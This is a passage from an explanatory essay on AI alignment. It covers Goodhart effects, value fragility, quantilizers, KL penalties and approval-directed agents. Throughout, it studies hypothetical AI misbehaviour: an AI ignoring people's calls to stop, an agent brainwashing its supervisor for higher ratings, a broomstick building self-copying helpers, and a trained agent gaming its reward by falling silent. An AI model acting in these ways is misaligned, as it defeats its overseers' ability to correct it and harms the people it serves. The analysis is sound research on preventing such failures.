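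In their second case, the errors follow a power law and are largest for the options with the lowest true value. Optimizing the proxy then drives the true value to its minimum. The true value averages 1 across all options. Among options with a proxy score above 100, the average falls to about one ten-thousandth if the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², and to about one hundred-millionth if that chance is 1/*x*⁴. The lighter tail gives the worse result because a large error is then an even stronger sign of a bad option. Designers therefore can't establish safety just by measuring how heavy the tail is.

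All these results depend on an assumed distribution of errors. Designers can estimate that distribution from ordinary options, but a world-optimizer selects from the far tail, where designers have little or no data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that systems that change their surroundings may themselves produce heavy tails through feedback loops, as when a recommender's choices alter what its users want. The results give some of the conditions under which a slightly wrong objective is harmless or disastrous, but we can't determine from them which conditions an actual world-optimizer would meet.

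### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing even one part of human values could make the future worthless. Without an aversion to boredom, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Without concern for contact with reality, everybody might live in a pleasant simulation, and without concern for consciousness, there might be nobody to enjoy anything. He also imagined an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, and wrote that if someone begins to change the bytes, the value of what an AI produces from the description falls rapidly.

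*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines fragility more generally. Value is fragile if, whenever two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will by default be worth little to the other. The best argument for fragility that Carlsmith knows of is based on extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may agree over a small range of options but disagree over the much larger range that an extreme search covers. The best option by one set is then no better than a random option by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to people. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight because it does not explain when or why the two sets should stop agreeing.

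Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, doubts that small differences are generally catastrophic. Carlsmith reports her point that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. They delete something entirely, and the 100-unit example shows how much worse that is than getting a weight wrong. In that example, the true value was √(*ab*), which weights *a* and *b* equally. If a proxy gives *a* 60% of the weight and *b* 40% (so that the score is *a*⁰·⁶*b*⁰·⁴), a perfect optimizer chooses 60 units of *a* and 40 of *b*, and people get 49 points instead of 50. At 90% and 10%, they still get 30. They lose nearly everything only when the weight of *b* gets close to zero.

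The disagreement is partly about what "slightly" means. Changing one byte of a description is a small edit, but it can turn a plus sign into a minus and reverse every judgment that follows. The 2*d* guarantee depends on how much two objectives' scores differ, not on the length of the edit, so a mutated description of happiness may be more than slightly wrong. Designers also cannot assume that every wrong weight is harmless, since Cross and colleagues proved that some proxies that respond to every attribute are still catastrophic.

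Carlsmith also objects that the usual paperclip example unfairly favours the case for fragility. Human values and paperclips are so different that even mild optimization for one produces hardly any of the other. He asks us to imagine instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its behaviour differed radically from what people want. He concludes that some degree of extremity in the optimization is important to the case for fragility, but that nobody knows how much is needed.

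He also lists exceptions. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, since none of these suffer. An AI that is easily satisfied and has some concern for what people value could also leave them well off. Suppose a small share of all resources gives it 99% of the utility it could ever get. Taking everything else would gain it only the last 1%, so even a weak concern for people might lead it to leave the rest to them.

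The argument for fragility may also prove too much. People's values differ at least slightly, so if any small difference ruins everything under extreme optimization, each person should dread the ideal future of nearly everyone else. The writer Scott Alexander made a similar point by comparing moral theories to train lines that run together for several stops and then separate. The theories agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but some versions of utilitarianism, taken to the extreme, would fill the universe with rats on heroin.

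Carlsmith finds other people's ideal futures much less alarming. He would not be surprised if many of them were pretty great by his own standards. This is an intuition rather than evidence, and if he is right, it may be because people share more of their values than a person and an AI would. He also notes that people have never had to rely on sharing exactly the same values, because laws and other checks stop anyone from optimizing the whole world alone. His later essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes building powerful AI safely as controlling both its motivations and its options. The more tightly people control its options, the less accurate its motivations have to be.

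Leaving out a value is therefore far more dangerous than modest errors in how values are weighted, and the claim that any small error is fatal remains unproven. But anyone building a world-optimizer would still have to show that its errors are harmless everywhere it can search.

### Moving the problem to the pointer

With a pointer, designers can tell the AI that its current objective is only an estimate of what people value, and let it improve the estimate as it learns. Arbital distinguishes between *V*, what people truly value; *T*, the target the designers formally define in the hope that it means *V*; and *U*, the AI's current estimate of *T*.

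As the AI learns more, *U* gets closer to *T*, which removes one source of Goodhart's curse. But this learning doesn't bring *T* closer to *V*, because the AI is only researching *T*. If *T* is defined wrongly, the AI will optimize for the wrong target more precisely as it learns.

Suppose the designers define human values by reference to people's brains, but the definition has a flaw. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence, so it listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that, under the definition, the best outcome is to give people heroin. It now knows all it needs to know about its target, *T*, so if people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new about *T* from them.

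In this story, the AI's uncertainty protected people only while it lasted. An AI that is unsure of its target can avoid options that might be terrible, as Armstrong's robot avoided unfamiliar objects. But this works only if the AI is unsure wherever its target is wrong. As it learns more about the target, it will become confident about some options that people would still object to.

Designers could choose a target, *T*, that the AI can never fully know, but Arbital argues that if no evidence can settle what *T* is, shouts of "stop" won't count as evidence either. The AI could instead be so cautious that it avoids anything people might conceivably hate, but then it might never act. Its frustrated programmers might turn the caution off in situations that seem safe, and the AI's search could exploit any mistake in how they defined those situations.

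A pointer still spares designers from writing out every value, but the definition must then be accurate. By the 2*d* rule, *T* must be close to *V* wherever the AI can search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training can't be relied on to give a system the specified goal, however good the specification. So with or without a pointer, there may be a further gap between *T* and what the AI pursues.

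### What language models already know

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of this problem look much easier. By his account, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that gives the value of any outcome and could in principle be connected to a maximizer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well, and anybody could ask it to judge an outcome.

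Barnett noted that an AI could understand people's values but lie about them or say nothing, which would make it useless for judging outcomes. GPT-4 does give its judgments when asked, and he thought they were nearly as good as an ordinary person's. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone of having predicted that AI systems would fail to understand human values.

Some of the dispute that followed was over what "human values" means. If it means what people say when asked about a situation, GPT-4 already knew a great deal about it. Yudkowsky's side often uses the phrase to mean what people would want after long reflection under ideal conditions, which ordinary people can't report either. Other critics accepted that GPT-4 judged everyday cases well but argued that stronger optimization requires more accurate values.

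In his 2024 note, Yudkowsky denied that his wish essay was a prediction about what machines could understand. A machine that understood the Outcome Pump's user perfectly would still help only if that understanding became part of the pump's target.

A system can know what people value without acting on those values. A con man may know exactly what his victim values and use that to rob him. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can represent people's values, but weaker evidence that those values guide what the model does. Barnett's proposal partly avoids this problem because it uses the model's judgments as the objective of a separate optimizer. The values don't have to guide the model itself, as long as it reports its judgments honestly.

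But the judge must stay accurate under a strong search. Suppose the person in the wheelchair connects the Outcome Pump to a language model that reads a description of each possible future and rates it. The model will give low ratings to the exploding gas main and the broken neck, which is a big improvement on measuring distance. But the pump will select whichever future gets the highest rating, and that might be one where a power surge corrupts the computer, or where the description happens to contain a string of words that the model rates far too highly.

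Researchers call inputs of the second kind adversarial examples. A commenter on Arbital's article suggested that Goodhart's curse in AI may largely be the problem of defending against them. The commenter also thought that optimizing a friend's values instead of one's own would probably go less badly, because friends share robust concepts and only weight them differently. If so, a model that has learned human concepts thoroughly might be a much safer judge than one that has learned only to imitate people's answers.

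Tests on everyday questions would not easily distinguish these two models. Suppose a judge is right about 999 futures in every 1,000 but gives its top rating to the remaining one, which is terrible. A system that considers a single random future will almost never pick a terrible one. A system that takes the best-rated of 1,000 will pick a terrible one at least 63% of the time, and with 10,000 the figure is above 99.99%. Barnett's evidence is therefore most encouraging for systems that choose among a few ordinary plans, since a good judge for them is now easy to get. It shows much less about whether the same judge could be safely connected to a world-optimizer.

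### The cost of agreeing on many values

Even with good judges, getting many values right takes a lot of communication. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of agreement, in which a group of people and AI systems must reach nearly the same judgments on a number of objectives, with high probability. He proves a lower bound on the communication this requires. Once there are enough objectives or participants, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid that communication. He concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a smaller set of objectives or giving some of them priority.

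Nayebi also considers participants who learn from a limited number of samples. If there are very many possible situations, the samples tend to miss rare ones with very bad outcomes, and these are the ones a strong optimizer is most likely to exploit. He therefore recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations where safety matters most, instead of spreading it evenly.

The lower bound is a worst-case result. People's actual values may take less communication to convey than the hardest cases in the theorem, because learning one value often reveals something about others. If the necessity claim is true, the result suggests that the makers of a world-optimizer would face an enormous job, though not necessarily an impossible one. It also gives developers a practical reason to prefer systems that can be safe with a short list of objectives.

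## Limiting how hard a system searches

An incomplete objective can be safe over a restricted set of options, so the irrelevance claim depends on whether anyone can build a powerful system that stays within such a set. Limited optimization, also called mild or soft optimization, is any design in which no stage of the search pushes its score to the extreme. Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the approach as "don't run the search", rather than running it and making sure it returns the right answer. Telling a machine not to try too hard isn't enough, as the example of the enchanted broomstick and its cauldron shows.

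### Three ways to flood the workshop

Suppose the broomstick's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron. Four buckets would fill it, but 4,000 score higher, so the broomstick floods the workshop. Arbital then supposes that the programmers foresee this and forbid the broomstick from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The broomstick uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers, and the workshop floods again.

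A yes-or-no goal doesn't stop the flood either, because the broomstick keeps trying to raise the chance that the cauldron is full. It might raise it from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. More generally, according to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a system will use up all the energy in the universe if spending one more erg (a tiny amount of energy) can always improve the result it expects.

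A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is a 95% chance of a full cauldron, careful pouring (say 99%) and flooding the workshop (99.99%) both pass, so the broomstick's choice depends on how it comes up with plans.

### One strong stage is enough

Planning has many stages, and Yudkowsky argues that strong optimization at any one of them can bring back the extreme plan. Arbital's example is a satisficer whose plan-suggesting part minimizes its own use of disk space. "Keep pouring" is a shorter program than "pour four buckets, check the level and stop". If that part searches a million plans for the shortest, it may suggest one that causes a flood, even though no part of the system is maximizing the water or the certainty. The satisficer will accept this plan because its 99.99% chance of success is above the 95% threshold.

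A strong stage does not always do harm. The broomstick might compute the shortest possible route from the well to the cauldron, which is maximal optimization, but its only options are routes across a floor. As in the 100-unit example, a stage sacrifices something valuable only if doing so improves its own score. Designers therefore can't tell from the final test whether a system is mild. They have to check what each stage optimizes and which options it has.

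A satisficer that needs only a 95% chance of a full cauldron may also build a maximizer, since a machine that maximizes that chance would bring it well above 95%. Armstrong made this point in the title of a 2011 essay, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of thinking but also approves of other ways.

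Limiting a system's effort wouldn't necessarily help. People write programs to save themselves work, and for a capable enough system, building a maximizer might take the least effort. Arbital therefore proposes that the optimization done by anything a system builds should count against the plan. That requires a way of measuring optimization, and even a thermostat does some, since it pushes one part of the world towards a target.

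### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't use a threshold. Her 2016 paper describes a *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the things a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do each. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random with the same relative odds as before. If *q* is 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything a person might conceivably do.

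Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as it was, and the rest become impossible. If *γ*(*a*) is the trusted probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability and *c*(*a*) any harm that is never negative, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*, and so

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives this limit as ten times the harm for *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. The proof does not depend on what the harm is, so the bound, unlike any list of patches, covers harms that nobody has thought of.

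Suppose the trusted distribution describes human apprentices, who flood the workshop once in every 1,000 attempts to fill the cauldron, a baseline harm of 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of a flood is at most 0.001/0.01, or 10%, and it reaches 10% only if every flooding plan ranks in the top 1%. With *q* = 0.000001, the bound is 0.001/0.000001, or 1,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out, and the top millionth of plans might all cause floods.

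To see how much caution lowers the score, suppose also that the apprentices' plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a flood subtracts one point. The top fraction *q* of plans then has an average score of 1 − *q*/2.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of a flood | Guaranteed average after floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 1% | 0.940 |
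| 0.045 | 0.978 | 2.2% | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% | 0.895 |
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.000 |

Most of the benefit comes from mild selection. Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the score but allows ten times as many floods.

Taylor also proved that no rule can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer while keeping to the 1/*q* limit for every possible harm. Such a rule cannot make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely, because that action might be the only harmful one. Its expected score is therefore highest when it makes the highest-scoring actions exactly 1/*q* times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

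A system can easily approximate a quantilizer by drawing *N* actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best, according to a comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to the idea. No action is then more than *N* times as likely as under that distribution. In the thousand-plan example, 10 of the 810 plans left after the ban (1.2%) were bad, so a system that takes the best of ten draws can pick a bad plan at most 12.3% of the time. The actual figure was about 12%.

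The same limit applies to how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer, whereas a satisficer has no such limit. If one apprentice in a million would respond to the task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

### What the guarantee leaves out

How useful Taylor's bound is depends on the distribution behind it. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, set out the conditions by dividing true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer states, and an implicit reward for everything else. People who demonstrate the task must show whatever the explicit reward omits. If the implicit reward in their demonstrations averages at least −*k* and is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus *k*/*q*.

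The condition that the implicit reward is never positive matters because benefits can hide large harms in an average. Suppose 99% of the apprentices' plans have unstated benefits worth 1 point, while the other 1% do unstated harm worth 99.1 points. The average is −0.001, which looks almost harmless. But if the harmful plans also have the highest explicit scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses one every time, and the other plans' benefits no longer offset the harm. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

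Taylor showed that repeated use can also undo the guarantee. Suppose the workshop has three taps, and apprentices open each one independently 1% of the time. One open tap does no harm, but three flood the room, which happens once in a million attempts by apprentices. If opening a tap always improves the score slightly, a broomstick that quantilizes each decision separately with *q* = 0.01 opens all three every time. Three decisions at *q* = 0.01 can therefore be as dangerous as one at *q* = 0.000001.

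The broomstick could instead quantilize the whole sequence of decisions at once, which brings the chance of a flood back down to at most one in 10,000. But over a hundred similar decisions, keeping the top 1% of sequences is roughly like keeping the top 95% of options at each step, which is hardly better than imitation. Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the harms of different decisions simply add up, but designers would have to know that they do.

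Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using demonstrations recorded by people. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its explicit reward measured how far it leaned. In another, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designers wanted to rule out. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the explicit reward in all three tasks. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while his systems only approximated one by learning from the best demonstrations.

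*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) covers the case where the reward signal is faulty in a few states. It describes a quantilizing agent, which visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those where it observed a high reward. Suppose there are 10,000 states with observed rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a fault gives one worthless state the highest reading. A maximizer goes to that state. The paper's rule sets the cut-off at 0.99 here, which leaves about a hundred states, so the quantilizing agent ends up in the faulty one about 1% of the time. This works because good states far outnumber faulty ones.

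### How accurate the objective has to be

The last column of the flood table peaks at *q* = 0.045 because the baseline harm is 0.001. If that harm were 0.00001, the best *q* would be about 0.0045, and the guaranteed average would rise to 0.996. Designers with a more reliable objective can therefore let a system search harder.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on error. If people will accept an expected loss of at most 0.1, the average error over the trusted distribution can be as high as 0.01 when *q* is 0.1, 0.001 when *q* is 0.01, and 0.0000001 when *q* is 0.000001. Jeremy Gillen put the general idea in the title of a 2023 essay on GreaterWrong, "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger".

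A quantilizer also needs only a limit on the average error over ordinary actions, which people can estimate from a sample, whereas the 2*d* rule for maximizers needs a limit on the error of every option the search can reach. If the errors are disasters that are easy to recognize, about 3,000 sampled actions with no disaster are enough to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in 1,000. The same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million samples.

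### Staying close to human behaviour

A related limit is the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning from human feedback. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this kind of training. This policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

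Suppose a flood has an original probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. The chance of a flood rises to about 0.3% with *β* = 1 and to about 96% with *β* = 0.1. Unlike the quantilizer, which can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/*q*, the penalty sets no fixed limit, because a higher reward always allows a larger multiple. Outputs that originally had zero probability still have zero probability.

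The penalty measures departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. Making an output certain when its original probability was *p* gives a divergence of ln(1/*p*) nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 diverges by about 4.6 nats, while a limit of 10 nats would allow a system to make a one-in-22,000 event certain.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit is weaker still when the original behaviour is only a learned imitation of people. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions people would never take. An agent that seeks high reward can then choose those actions.

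The proof is for an idealized imitator that considers every possible program as a theory of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the best theory is that apprentices pour four buckets. A rival theory says that they pour four buckets until they see a red cauldron, and then do whatever puts the most water on the floor. If no red cauldron has ever appeared, both theories fit the records equally well, and the rival has less weight only because its program is longer. Each extra bit halves its weight. If it is 20 bits longer (a real program of this kind would need many more), it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and the agent can act on it while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats.

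More training data helps very little, because it rules out the rival only if it includes a red cauldron, and other simple events will still be new. The penalty for switching also applies only once, however long the agent runs. A per-word limit that looks tight can therefore be loose overall, since 0.01 nats per word adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 words.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with Mixtral writing the student's lines, and rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent used much of it early on to switch to silence, and the student then said nothing either. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty exchanges into the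 conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably, but the original was still rated better 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the imitation of them. The experiment tests only part of their argument, because the proof relies on reward-maximizing behaviour having a short description, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The proof also concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

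Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps all the theories of human behaviour that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three theories give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the real people. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a system kept this close to human behaviour will give up some of its potential.

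### Targets and restrictions on plans

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that don't maximize any objective. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes goals in the form of constraints, which the project calls aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of some variable equal to a target. The agent passes the target forward from each step to the next, and is guaranteed to meet it if the target is feasible.

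A broomstick that aims for an expected value of four buckets has no reason to prefer pouring 4,000 to pouring four. But it could also meet that target by pouring nothing 99.9% of the time and 4,000 buckets the other 0.1%, so something else must guide the agent to an acceptable way of meeting the target. The project's later work adds safety criteria for this purpose. If the agent then optimized a safety score as hard as it could, that would be a strong optimization stage of the kind Yudkowsky warned about.

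Designers can also narrow a system's options directly. An impact penalty counts against any plan with large side effects, so a well-designed one would stop a broomstick from flooding the workshop. The broomstick might still do something strange to reduce its impact to zero, such as freezing everything else in the room. Arbital therefore recommends combining the penalty with mild optimization, so that the system searches less hard for plans that exploit flaws in how the penalty measures impact. Another method is to approve categories of plan, for example by allowing only plans that resemble carrying water in buckets. This excludes self-copying broomsticks even if nobody has thought of them, but it also excludes using a hose, and somebody has to decide which resemblances count. Arbital warns that limiting a system's abilities is harder than it sounds, because a general intelligence doesn't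 have separate modules for cars and planes that designers could set to different levels.

### What a limited system still has to know

According to Arbital, if limited optimization works, it leaves "just ambiguity as a (severe) problem". The instruction "fill the cauldron", for example, doesn't specify what to fill it with, or whether to tip out the soup already in it. A system that isn't searching for extremes has no systematic tendency to pick the worst reading, but it can still pick a bad one.

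Even mild selection can make a common harm certain. Suppose one apprentice in ten tips out the soup, which leaves room for more water in the cauldron and so scores slightly higher. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may then tip out the soup every time. Its guarantee protects better against catastrophes that people almost never cause than against the ordinary damage they often do. Its makers therefore don't need to specify whether a galaxy of identical pleasures would be worth having, but they do need to specify common harms such as losing the soup.

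Much of this knowledge can come from the trusted distribution. Apprentices rarely flood workshops because they care about floors, books and one another, and a record of what they do reflects this. The quantilizer therefore still relies on human values, but nobody has to list them, and it needs them only for situations that people actually face. It also copies its demonstrators' faults. If they waste water or overwork the donkey that carries it, so will the system, unless its explicit reward covers these things. A language model could supply some of the missing judgments, since according to Barnett, GPT-4 was already nearly as good as an ordinary person at judging everyday cases.

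The number of uses matters too. If people cause a particular serious harm once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may cause it once in 100,000. At 10,000 uses a day, that is one serious harm every ten days on average. A widely used system therefore needs information about harms that any one person could safely ignore.

A quantilizer's safety guarantee is weaker for harder tasks. To find a plan that makes up only a fraction *u* of what people might do, it needs a *q* of about *u*. If harmful plans make up a fraction *h*, its chance of choosing one can be as high as *h*/*u*. Nearly every apprentice can fill a cauldron, so *u* is close to 1 and the bound is reassuringly low. But perhaps only one in a billion of the research plans that people might try would cure a particular cancer. The bound then helps only if harmful plans are much rarer than that, and among people's plans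 they surely are not. The designers would first have to remove the harmful plans from the trusted distribution, including strange ones that no person has ever tried. To do that, they would need much of the knowledge of values that limited optimization was supposed to make unnecessary.

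## Agents that do not choose by ranking every plan

Concerns about edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies are both based on a system that scores its options and takes the best. Even a quantilizer scores its options, although it doesn't always choose the top one. Some researchers doubt that capable AI has to work this way, and Christiano raised this objection in comments on Arbital's articles.

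Christiano wrote that maximizing X while ruling out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed", so he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Designers who can't define what they want have to build something that doesn't maximize a definition of it.

Yudkowsky then tried to state his disagreement with Christiano. He thought the advanced systems that matter would choose actions for their consequences, or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected Christiano to answer that agents guided by approval don't do this, but he bet that they would turn out to do it once somebody spelled out how they worked.

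### Approval in place of a goal

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* notes that most thinking about AI safety had concerned machines that pursue goals. An approval-directed agent instead takes the action its user would most approve of. He later grouped it with agents that do what the user would tell them or prefer them to do, and called them all act-based agents. They rely on people's preferences about the next step. For example, someone watching a chess program may think castling looks best, want the program to win, and hope for a fulfilling life. An act-based agent would use the opinion about castling. Christiano admitted on Arbital that the key difference between act-based agents and ordinary goal-directed ones was not entirely clear.

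He expected these agents to tolerate large errors. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of a plan that kills them. He compared the right interpretation of a user's preferences to a point inside a massive crater of good-enough ones. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate them, so the user can correct its remaining errors. Such an AI would need far less than complete values, because the user would supply them as the work went on.

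The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thought people could keep up if other AI systems helped them and they needed no more than a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

In his formal version, given in *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes *V*(*a*), the extent to which its operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. The agent still maximizes, but it scores each action by what the operator would think of it rather than by its consequences. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains why the difference matters, building on an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. Suppose an agent can either report honestly, which its supervisor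 would rate at 6 both now and later, or brainwash the supervisor, who would then rate the result at 10. An agent that maximizes the later rating chooses brainwashing. An approval-directed agent uses the supervisor's current opinion of each plan, which is 0 for brainwashing, so it reports honestly.

If there is also a third plan, which the supervisor would rate at 9 because they have missed something terrible about it, the approval-directed agent chooses that one. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts of this kind. One is that the agent is supposed to avoid searching for the highest score because people would disapprove of the search, but nobody has specified the mathematics it would use instead, so it may end up doing much the same thing. In a comment on Arbital, Carey accepted the crater argument for actions drawn from the range of things people do, as a quantilizer's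 are, but he expected edge instantiation to return if the agent optimizes over actions instead.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano makes his most detailed argument in the comments on Arbital's article about task-limited systems. Yudkowsky preferred a genie that takes short-term orders from people and checks with them as it works. Christiano thought this would soon become impractical, because every decision of any length would need a person, and people would need AI advice to make those decisions. If each human decision draws on advice from ten AI systems, and each system needs a human decision of its own, four levels of advice require 10,000 human decisions at the bottom level alone.

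He proposed replacing most of the people's answers with predictions. He would start with a genie that behaves safely as long as somebody answers its questions, then build a pseudo-genie that differs only in how it gets the answers. Each time the genie would have consulted a person, the pseudo-genie asks a real person with some small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would say and carries on as if they had said it.

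Christiano's weak claim about this system is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim is that, if the user behaves sensibly, only a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong could cause a new catastrophe. He set aside one exception, in which the AI suspects it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

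He fully expected the pseudo-genie not to predict instructions that would foreseeably kill him. He wrote that this prediction doesn't require full coverage of human values or a subtle definition of dying. A wrong guess about people would usually make the system do something they regret for a while, and he saw no reason for it to turn the system into a competent pursuer of alien goals. He also thought a classifier could learn to flag most instructions that would provoke vigorous objections, as long as nothing was searching for plans to get past it.

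Christiano gives a reason to think that replacing people's answers with predictions adds little danger, and therefore that a safe genie wouldn't need people for long. He doesn't establish that the original genie is safe. If that genie contains a search that finds fatal plans its user would approve, the pseudo-genie has the same search.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed with most of the weak claim but insisted that the predictions would have to be accurate, not just reasonable given the evidence. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The mistake looks absurd to the person, though the guess was sensible given what the AI knew. People's values may contain similar surprises, which he took as a reason to keep consulting real people.

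Small errors can also add up. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of giving an important warning in each round of instructions, and the project ends in disaster without it. Over 100 independent rounds, a real user would give the warning at least once with a probability of about 63%. A pseudo-genie that always uses the most likely prediction would never produce it, because in any single round the user will probably give no warning. Drawing predictions at random in the right proportions would restore the 63%. But if the pseudo-genie put the chance of a warning at 0.01% per round instead of 1%, the warning would come up in only about 1% of projects.

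Yudkowsky's main objection applies even if the predictions are perfect. Some other part of the system may search for proposals and find one that would kill the user but that the user would mistakenly approve. The pseudo-genie would correctly predict the approval and go ahead. Yudkowsky expected to find such a search in any approval-based design. He also expected Christiano to respond by adding a feature to exclude it, and this exchange to repeat several times. He wrote that an AI design that does useful work and never kills anybody unless it makes a factual error would be a full solution in principle, but he didn't think Christiano had presented one.

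Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought the pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to its user's death, and Yudkowsky said yes. As Christiano described it on Arbital, the worry was that a system might learn that people maximize some kind of utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and predict that they would endorse a fatal action because it scores highest. Christiano replied that any person would find this prediction comically bad. He thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

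Christiano's position is most convincing when the pseudo-genie's proposals resemble instructions people already give, because nothing then selects for people's mistakes. A search through thousands of proposals would select for those mistakes, as it would for the errors of a language model used as a judge. Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends more on how the system finds its proposals than on how well it predicts people. In another exchange on Arbital, he also worried that nobody could test whether he or Christiano was right until the stage when a failure would be critical.

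### Pride as a working example

Byrnes defends approval-directed agents but rejects the training methods Christiano proposed for them. He thinks people already work partly this way. A man who takes pride in his honesty probably admires someone who values honesty, and would love that person's approval. He could get it by tricking his hero into thinking him honest. But he judges the plan by imagining what his hero would think of it now, so the plan appals him. This can happen even if the hero is dead or a cartoon character.

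If pride can guide a human brain, a similar motivation might guide an AI, but Byrnes names two unsolved problems. A person considers several plans a second, so real supervisors could never judge an AI's plans one by one, and a learned substitute would have to do it. The first problem is that the substitute may be wrong where it matters. The second is that it would know only what the supervisor knows, so it couldn't assess a new idea in physics whose terms the supervisor has never heard. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes offers pride only as evidence that this kind of motivation is possible, and doesn't claim to have a plan for building such an AI.

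### Caring about the work or about the grade

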